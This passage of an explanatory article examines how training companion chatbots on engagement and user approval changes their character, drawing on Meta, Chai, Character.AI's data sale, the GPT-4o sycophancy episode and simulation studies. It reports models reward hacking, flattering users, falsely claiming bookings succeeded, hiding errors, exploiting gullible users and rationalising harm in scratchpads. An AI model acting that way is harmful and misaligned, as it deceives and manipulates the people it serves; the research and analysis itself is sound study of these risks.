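The lift is the percentage by which the new model's group exceeds the current model's group. If people with the current model use it on an average of two days out of seven, an 8.8% lift in breadth means people with the new model average about 2.18 days.

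The table gives the results for the eight versions that Meta released after the launch, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version and release | Lift in breadth (%) | Lift in depth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8, August 2024 | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| 9, September 2024 | 1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| 10, September 2024 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) |
| 11, October 2024 | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) |
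| 12, November 2024 | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| 13, January 2025 | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) |
| 14, February 2025 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) |
| 15, March 2025 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) |

Nie and colleagues' figures show that six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, though they write that seven did. Breadth fell only in version 8, and depth only in version 12. For versions 10, 11, 13 and 14, the intervals for both measures lie entirely above zero. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions.

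That is still strong evidence that the process made people use the characters more, though changes in what the characters wrote do not explain the whole increase. Meta added image generation in version 9, and in a separate test, this feature raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model, about as much as that version's entire gain.

Depth can also rise because people who send few messages leave. Suppose five people send 2 messages each in a week and five others send 20 each, for an average of 11. If a new, more intense Mira puts off the first five and the others carry on as before, depth rises to 20, even though the total falls from 110 messages to 100. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both. But a seven-day test would miss anyone the new Mira drove away after a month.

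Meta uses these tests to choose training methods as well as finished models. It switched to GRPO after a model trained with it had 1.52% more breadth than one trained with an online form of DPO. Users did not supply the main reward in reinforcement learning, but their engagement helped decide which of the resulting models Meta released and how it trained the next one.

### Chai's reward from user behaviour

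Chai Research had published a more direct method in 2023. Irvine and colleagues started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary conversational data had made its replies bland. They then trained a reward model directly on users' behaviour, without annotators. Their dataset contained 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, and a record of what the user did next.

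They tried several definitions of a good reply. One counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it, and a threshold of two messages worked better than one. Another counted a reply as good if the user did not ask the app to regenerate it. The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies, but 84.3% of the ratings were the maximum four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings produced no clear increase in conversation length.

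The chat model wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest. In a 30-day trial on new users, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with a system that had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Increase in conversation length | Increase in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | 23.6% | 12.1% |
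| The user does not regenerate the reply | 3.6% | 24.7% |
| Both | 16.8% | 30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 percentage points and are relative, so an increase of 30.3% would take retention from, for example, 10% to about 13%. The reward that lengthened conversations most brought the fewest people back a month later. Perhaps people will answer a reply they find dull or irritating, whereas pressing the regenerate button clearly shows that they wanted a different one. "Engagement" covers behaviours that don't always increase together, and a company's choice among them may affect the character its model develops.

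Irvine and colleagues trained the reward model on user behaviour but did not use it to update the chat model's weights. They planned to fine-tune the chat model and the reward model in turn on user conversations in future work, a process they called a data flywheel. Williams and colleagues' description of Chai as a case of retraining on user feedback is therefore too strong for this experiment.

Selecting among replies can change the character that users meet even if the chat model itself stays the same. Suppose that one in ten of the model's replies contains a guilt trip and the reward model always ranks those highest. The chance that at least one of four candidates contains a guilt trip is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so users would see more than three times as many guilt trips. With 16 candidates, which Chai also tried, the chance would be about 81%. The company could reverse the effect at once by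 removing the filter, but it would be harder to undo if the company had trained the chat model on the selected replies.

### What is public about Replika and Character.AI

Nie and colleagues call the design and methods of Replika and Character.AI opaque. The main public evidence for Replika is chief executive Eugenia Kuyda's remark about fine-tuning on user feedback. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) cites a disclosure in which Character.AI acknowledges training its models on users' interactions.

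These statements show that user data reached the training process at both companies, but not which user signals counted as success at Character.AI, whether a reward model was trained on them, or how any version's behaviour differed from the last. Some of the missing information probably exists. According to the state filings Jones describes, Character.AI told a prospective buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied.

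### Who owns the logs?

That buyer appeared because Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 and offered its platform, models and stored conversations for sale. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered by minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL CHALLENGES PLAN TO AUCTION OFF CHARACTER.AI USERS’ PRIVATE CHATS* (2026). The chats included sexual role-play and conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders.

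Many users may have thought their chats were confidential. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the Justice Department, in a filing, quoted a Character.AI chatbot describing itself as a safe, confidential space. In the same filing, the department called the company's privacy policy ambiguous and asked for an independent ombudsman to advise the court. An ombudsman took up the post in November.

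The first contract with the eventual winner, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, set a price of $10 million. It required a court order allowing the chats to move "without requiring any further consent", as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Character.AI's promises in the contract about its users' consent would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after the sale.

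The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that the buyer could ignore requests to delete data, use the chats however it liked and resell them, although Character.AI had told users in its policy that it did not sell personal information for money. They also pointed to a federal law that bars companies from sharing the personal information of children under 13 without verified parental permission. They asked the court to exclude from any sale children's chats, other sensitive data and, as Jones reports, the models trained on such data.

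Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform and models with a bid worth more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, backs the buyer (Constantin, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, 2026). Disney won a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The sales still needed court approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

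The buyer would get adult users' chat histories, so that people could carry on their conversations, but not under-18 accounts or their data. This meets part of the states' objection, but the buyer would also get the AI models, and the announcement makes no exception for models trained on minors' chats. Deleting a conversation from a database does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Jones notes that it is still unknown whether Sewell Setzer's conversations helped train Character.AI's models.

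In 2022 American regulators made the company formerly known as Weight Watchers destroy any models or algorithms it had built from young children's data collected through its Kurbo programme. The Federal Trade Commission imposed a similar order on the photo app Everalbum. Such an order in the Character.AI case would require someone to work out which models were trained on which chats. If the court instead approves the transfer of adults' chats without restricting their use, the new owner could train another version on them and choose a different measure of success.

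## Why does rewarding engagement change a model's character?

Training on a reward makes a model write high-scoring messages more often. If people answer clingy messages more often than easygoing ones, and the reward counts answers, the trained model will write more clingy messages. This can happen without anyone choosing clinginess or the model planning to keep people talking.

The arithmetic behind this argument is simple and well established. It is harder to tell whether real rewards favour clingy or flattering replies. The evidence is mixed and comes from laboratory tests of reward models, user ratings of general-purpose assistants, and Meta's measurements of its own companion models.

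### The selection formula

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually combines two goals. It raises the reward, and it penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, often a copy saved before training began. For a conversation x, the ideal result is the set of reply probabilities π that maximises

(average reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. It is the average, over replies the new model would write, of the logarithm of each reply's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. β is the penalty for each unit of divergence.

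The solution is

π_new(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Here π_ref(y | x) is the old probability of reply y, and r(x, y) is its reward. The exponential turns the reward into a multiplier that rises steeply with the reward. A small β makes the multipliers very unequal, so high-reward replies become much more likely, while a large β keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones. Z(x) is the sum of old probability times multiplier over all replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

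*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines of calculus. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't gain anything, so r − β log(new/old) must be the same for every reply. Rearranging that condition gives the formula, which physicists know as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had used it for years before language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

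### Three ways to answer "goodnight"

Suppose a user says goodnight to Mira and the model has only three possible replies. It can say "Sleep well!", ask a new question about his sister's wedding, or write "Fine, leave me here by myself." The reward for each reply is the chance that he writes back, and β is 0.1. The numbers are invented.

| Mira's reply | Starting probability | Reward | After one round | After two rounds |
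|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.003 |
| New question | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Guilt trip | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

For the first round, the formula multiplies 0.90 by e², 0.09 by e⁵ and 0.01 by e⁷, which gives 6.65, 13.36 and 10.97. Dividing each by their total, 30.97, gives the new probabilities. The reply that the model used to write once in a hundred goodnights now appears in about a third of them.

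The penalty keeps the model from always guilt-tripping after the first round. A model that always guilt-tripped would get a reward of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.46, for a net score of 0.24. The mixture in the table gets a reward of 0.51 and a penalty of 0.16, for a net score of 0.34.

The second round uses the first round's model as its reference, so the penalty measures the distance from a model that already guilt-trips a third of the time. Two such rounds have exactly the same effect as one round with β halved. If the company had kept the original model as the reference, every repeat of the training would have given 0.21, 0.43 and 0.35 again.

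Meta's method falls between the two, because its reference moves during training but each new version apparently starts again from Llama. A company that keeps fine-tuning its latest model and resets the reference each time would be closer to the two-round example.

A reward for respecting goodbyes can change the outcome if it is large enough. If the company adds 0.5 to the score of a plain goodbye, that reply ties with the guilt trip at 0.7. The plain goodbye rises to 98%, and the guilt trip stays at about 1% in every later round. Adding only 0.3 leaves the guilt trip ahead, which delays the change but doesn't prevent it. Guilt trips then reach 7% after one round, 36% after two and 80% after three.

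The example also assumes that the training finds the ideal solution and that the rewards stay the same between rounds. Someone who hears a guilt trip every night might stop answering, or delete the app. That would lower the reward for guilt trips, but only if the company measured these reactions and updated the reward.

Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues give good reason to think that people answer manipulative farewells more than neutral ones. But no company has published the rewards its model gives to different farewells, so we can't use the table to estimate how quickly a real product would change.

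### The conditions for amplification

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to work out when training makes an unwanted trait more common. Their main subject is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. They measure it as agreement with a false belief. Their first result, however, covers any trait that a reply either has or lacks:

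change in the trait's frequency = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the share of replies that had the trait before training. The multiplier exp(r/β) averages m₁ among replies with the trait and m₀ among the others. For Mira's guilt trips, p is 0.01, m₁ is about 1,097, m₀ is about 20 and Z is about 31. The share of replies with guilt trips therefore rises by 0.34, from 0.01 to 0.35, as in the table.

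The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the model never shows the trait, because reweighting replies can't create a reply that had no chance of appearing. A model that very rarely guilt-trips therefore has some protection, though perhaps not much, since Mira's guilt trips started at only 1%. Real training also changes weights that many replies share, so it can have effects that the formula leaves out.

The direction of the change depends on whether m₁ is larger than m₀. When the penalty is strong and the model moves only a little, this depends on which group has the higher average reward. When the penalty is weak, a few replies with unusually high rewards can determine the direction. For example, suppose 99 in every 100 guilt trips score 0.1, one scores 0.9, and all other replies score 0.3. With β at 1, training makes guilt trips rarer. With β at 0.1, it makes them more common because the guilt trip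 that scores 0.9 has such a large multiplier, though a developer who checked only the average scores would expect them to become rarer.

Training can spread a trait that the reward model can't detect, as long as the trait tends to accompany something that scores well. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text given to their reward model, but the chat model's average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the chat model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the training conversations. Replies with emojis may also have had cheerier wording, which the reward model could still detect.

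Shapira and colleagues then ask where a biased reward comes from. Many reward models, including Meta's, learn from people's choices between two replies. In the ideal case, with unlimited data, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that people pick the agreeing one. This gap can be negative even when people prefer agreement in most pairs, because a strong objection to occasional outrageous flattery can outweigh a mild liking for the ordinary kind. For example, if people choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward favours correction.

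To measure how often reward models favour agreement, researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

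They also tested whether this gap predicts behaviour. A model wrote several replies to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others. This is good laboratory evidence for the mechanism, but it also shows that selection often benefits the user. The prompts were quiz questions, and nobody has repeated the test with goodbyes or declarations of love.

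The theory suggests penalising the unwanted trait just enough to keep it at its original frequency. A penalty of about 0.40 would keep Mira's guilt trips at 1%, but the new question would rise to 66%, because the penalty doesn't apply to other ways of prolonging the conversation. The method also needs software that recognises guilt trips, and during training the model may learn phrasings that the software misses. Shapira and colleagues prove that their correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't yet trained a model with it.

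### Do people reward flattery?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found less bias in human judgments than the usual explanation of sycophancy implies. They graded replies in three public collections of human preferences by how far each validated what the user had said. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three.

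Much of the preference for validation was also reasonable, because it appeared where the user was right. The collections differed in cases where the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the preference for validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

Chatbot Arena's votes come from users of an open website, while HH-RLHF's come from paid crowdworkers who were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. The contrast fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people are more likely to reward agreement when they judge replies to their own messages, because they may share the mistake in the question. The collections differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence. If the conjecture is right, it matters a great deal for engagement logs, where the reward always comes from the behaviour of the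 person in the conversation.

Ratings on Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, are closer to an engagement log. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

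However, ratings were lower than average when the conversation showed that users had already followed the assistant's advice against their own values, which they often regretted. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because those users hadn't noticed. Users can therefore give a thumbs-up before they recognize the harm. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

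A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not show the same preference as the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested this Anthropic reward model on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgment. Choosing the reply it scored highest, from up to 32 candidates, did not much change how often the assistant took over the user's judgment, so training with this reward model would probably have neither encouraged the behaviour nor reduced it.

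Companies increasingly use language models instead of people to judge replies, which can introduce its own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring rules for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". The researchers chose 20 qualities likely to encourage sycophancy and trained a small Llama model on rules promoting each quality and on rules promoting its opposite.

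After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the qualities agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps and 1.7 after 500. The selection formula predicts an effect that grows with training, but this one was small even though the researchers had looked for the worst cases. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the effect was positive for some and negative for others. A companion company that asks for "warmth" could also get some unwanted agreement, depending on how it writes the rules.

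### Version 12 and the changes in Meta's models

Training a model too hard for a reward score can reduce engagement, as happened with the twelfth version of Meta's companion model. Before release, Meta measured how often its reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50 to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, but only 43.7% on prompts from Meta's internal test chats. In the test on users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

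Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. Training had pushed the model towards replies unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores for such replies were unreliable. This is reward hacking, where a model scores well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to stand for. Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

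This safeguard might not catch a clingy Mira. The test on users exposed Version 12 because that version was a commercial failure. If guilt trips do keep people talking, a model that used them could have a modest win rate and excellent engagement figures. The reward would measure engagement correctly, and the harm would come from choosing engagement as the goal.

Nie and colleagues describe four biases that helped to keep user signals out of Meta's reinforcement learning:

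- **Delayed feedback.** People often ignore a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the signal favours long answers over questions.
- **Flattering endings.** People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model can learn that pleasantries earn approval.
- **Different habits for different uses.** The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can exploit this by recognising the type of conversation without judging the reply.
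- **Earlier mood.** The reward model may respond to how happy the user already seemed and pay too little attention to the latest reply.

Given the bias towards flattering endings, two user signals from the same app could push Mira's character in opposite directions when a user says goodbye. A thumbs-up after "have a good night" rewards her for letting the user go, while a signal that counts replies within ten minutes rewards her for keeping him talking.

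The tone of Meta's models changed between the first and fifteenth versions. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share of preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%. The share Meta classed as cooperative, meaning the model was willing to help and did not resist needlessly, rose from under 60% to over 80%. Refusals of harmless requests in user traffic fell from more than 20% to less than 5%.

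These are changes in persona, and Meta wanted most of them. Few people want a chatbot to lecture them. But a model that is cheerier, objects less and goes along with more could be better company or more sycophantic. Meta's response metrics, which don't cover manipulation or dependence, can't be used to tell which.

The best evidence that engagement training need not distort a character is the fall in broken character instructions, from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But most of the fall came before the public launch, with version 7 already at 7.5%. Meta had little user traffic at that stage, and its annotators were correcting replies that broke the instructions. The result shows that a company can train a model both to engage users and to follow character instructions when it rewards both. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when logs from millions of users become the main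 source of training conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public example of user feedback apparently changing a model's character involves ChatGPT rather than a companion app. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people extravagantly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

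Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's general instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

According to the longer post-mortem, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

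A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.3, while the thumbs reward scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main reward carries 90% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.58 to 0.36. If the two rewards carry equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.60 to 0.50. Changing only the weights is therefore enough to make training push the model toward flattery.

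OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

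*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with current and former employees. OpenAI had compared several candidate versions in the A/B test, and people were more likely to return daily to the one it chose. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too eager to keep the conversation going. Staff later concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

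So user approval may have influenced the model twice, first as a reward during training and then as a reason to choose that version over the alternatives. This is the closest thing to a real-world demonstration of the selection argument, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs reward.

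The new reward can't explain everything, either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged. OpenAI had kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory generally increased it.

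## Does training on user approval teach a model to manipulate?

In simulations, training on user approval can teach a model to manipulate. Williams and colleagues repeatedly retrained a safety-trained model on the approval of simulated users, some of whom liked harmful replies. The model learned to encourage drug use, lie about bookings and endorse political violence. When only 2% of the users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give such replies only to them.

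Unlike the GPT-4o episode, the 2024 experiment provides a controlled comparison of the same model before and after training on approval. But it had no real users, and none of its simulated chatbots was a companion. Later studies with newer models mostly found similar effects, but nobody appears to have trained a companion model on real users' approval and then tested it for manipulation.

### Four simulated services

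Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that none repeated during a training run. Another language model then rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10.

In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and replies like the thumbs-down examples less likely. Unlike DPO, KTO doesn't need two replies to the same message, so it suits the ratings an app collects. The updated model held the next batch of conversations, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

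| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a habit the user wanted to keep | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking help | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | A risk that the user took and enjoyed | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
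| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

In the booking setting, the software always returned an error that the user could not see. When one user wanted an anniversary dinner at a rooftop restaurant, the trained model said it had reserved the table. In the advice setting, a simulated transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of their anti-rejection drug. The model suggested taking a little break, and the patient later said the break felt freeing.

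Before training on user ratings, the model gave some bad advice about what to do and often agreed with users about politics, but otherwise behaved almost entirely safely. Training on ratings alone overrode its earlier safety training. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme, and the share of harmful replies on the most dangerous therapy topics eventually reached 100%.

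The models' harmful habits also carried over to topics that the researchers had left out of training, and the model trained to give advice on actions consistently lied about bookings.

### Two users in a hundred

Many people who tell a chatbot therapist about an addiction would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore made their test more realistic by dividing the therapy users into two groups. Gameable users, who can be led to give positive feedback by harmful means, rated encouragement highly, while the others preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a memory feature might supply. The notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot.

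After training in which 2% of users were gameable, the model behaved harmfully only with those users. To illustrate this, the researchers gave it two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The versions differed only in a few character traits. When the notes described Mateo as willing to explore the causes of his anger, the model praised his courage and offered to help. When they described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

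A calculation with invented ratings shows why this policy earns more than treating everyone alike.

| Reply | Rating from a gameable user | Rating from another user |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 9 | 2 |
| Sound advice | 4 | 8 |

If 2% of users are gameable, a model that gives everyone sound advice earns an average of 7.92, and one that encourages everyone earns 2.14. A model that encourages only the gameable users and gives the rest sound advice earns 8.02.

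An average gain of only 0.10 can still change a model, because the selection formula applies to each conversation separately, and in a gameable user's conversation encouragement scores five points higher than sound advice. If the notes let the model tell the groups apart, the preferences of the other 98% have little effect on what it writes to the gullible Mateo.

Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share. In their experiments, the rate of harm to gameable users was almost the same regardless of those users' share of the population. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. Similarly, if 2% of an app's million rated conversations were gameable, the model would still have 20,000 examples to learn from.

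The model does have to recognise them, however. Call its estimate of the chance that a user is gameable q. With the ratings above, encouragement pays when

9q + 2(1 − q) > 4q + 8(1 − q),

which means when q is above 6/11, or about 55%. If half of all users are gameable, a cue that is slightly more common among them is enough. If only 2% are, the odds start at 1 to 49, and the cue has to be about 59 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. Notes that call someone gullible may well be that informative. A single message from a stranger usually won't be.

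Follow-up experiments, in which half the users were gameable, tested how strong a cue the model needed to tell them from other users. When the two groups' opening messages differed only subtly, the model struggled to tell them apart in conversations with one exchange but could do so in conversations with two. When the openings were identical, it had to rely on the user's next message and made more mistakes. In this case, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users.

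The model could also learn from cues unrelated to vulnerability. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to exploit the first group faster than it had with notes about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suspect that describing a user as gullible made the safety-trained model more careful at first. Deleting words such as "lonely" or "dependent" from a companion's memory might therefore give little protection, because ordinary facts collected over months could identify the same people.

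### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding standard safety examples to every round of training made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. They tested several versions of this filter, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that turned the rejected conversations into negative examples, but none worked well in every setting.

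In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still became harmful. By the end of training in therapy talk, the filter was rejecting almost everything. Williams and colleagues think the model extrapolated from the borderline replies that got through. If slightly indulgent replies consistently score higher than slightly firmer ones, training can make the model more indulgent than any example it has seen. In the same way, a preference for "I'll miss you" over "Goodnight" might lead Mira to guilt-trip users, even if a filter had removed every guilt trip from the logs.

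In booking help, the filter removed the lies, but the model learned to hide errors by discouraging users from booking. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. The ticket system had failed, but the model didn't mention it. Instead, it agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. The filter often let such replies through, although its instructions specifically described hiding errors as deception. A user would discover a false booking on arrival, but might never notice being steered away from making one.

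### Benchmarks and written reasoning

Standard tests missed much of the change. Williams and colleagues ran two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. In the results below, higher scores are worse.

| Model | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback on work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
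| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. The one trained with extra safety data scored clearly better than the original on all three tests, but it was still harmful in therapy conversations. It had learned from the safety data to do well on the kind of question used in benchmarks.

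These results probably have two causes. The benchmark prompts contained no notes about a gullible user, so nothing in them would trigger the targeted behaviour. The tests also did not measure some of the harm. A model can lie about every restaurant booking without becoming more sycophantic about quiz questions or more likely to use toxic language.

Williams and colleagues also asked trained models to write out their reasoning in a private scratchpad before answering, something the models had not done during training. The researchers found a few open plans to exploit someone's weakness, but more often they found arguments that the harmful reply was good for the user. In one extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user. The model usually recommended the drug anyway, in one case reasoning that the doctors were wrong. It advised against the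 drug in only one of 20 attempts. The researchers call this pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is short for reinforcement learning).

Some of the scratchpads would be alarming in a companion app. When one simulated user wanted a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent, the model listed building "a strong and dependent relationship" with her among its reasons for encouraging her. But its instructions told it to keep asking why it wanted each goal until it reached its root motivation, so it may have made up a motive to comply. These passages are weak evidence of a hidden plan, though they are better evidence that a company can't rely on a model's written reasoning to correct or reveal what training has taught it.

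### How much do the simulations prove?

The researchers built an opportunity for manipulation into every setting. The booking software always failed, risky choices turned out to be enjoyable, and the gameable users followed instructions to reward harmful replies. The experiments therefore can't show how often approval training causes manipulation in real products. Williams and colleagues accept this, and say they wanted to show that it can do so in plausible situations.

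They also argue that only a small minority of real users would need to respond like this. People may reward agreement, rate a reply before its consequences are clear, or fail to see what the software has done. A few may deliberately reward bad behaviour. Such users surely exist, but it is less certain that their feedback is consistent enough to learn from. Real people rate few replies and for many reasons, whereas the simulated users rated every reply by the same rule. In three of the four settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was both the rater and the model being trained, so it may have learned to exploit weaknesses peculiar to Llama.

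Another concern is that a model with 8 billion weights is small by current standards. The researchers repeated the experiments with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and harmful behaviour emerged in those too. A much larger model's safety training might be harder to undo, but the model might also be better at spotting gameable users, so it is hard to say which way the result would change.

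For companion models, the study's most important limitation is that its conversations had only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten exchanges, training became unstable and harm did not increase much. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That prediction is reasonable, but their experiments provide no evidence that a model can learn to make someone dependent over weeks.

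Williams and colleagues simulated users because repeatedly deploying such models to real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult. For evidence from real people, they cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which training on human judgments led models to mislead evaluators on factual and coding questions. They expect users to be easier to manipulate than paid annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. The 2024 study makes the simulated results more credible, but persuading someone that a wrong answer is right is very different from making them feel guilty about logging off.

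### Newer models and other kinds of approval

Training on the approval of an audience has had weaker and less consistent effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. They then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

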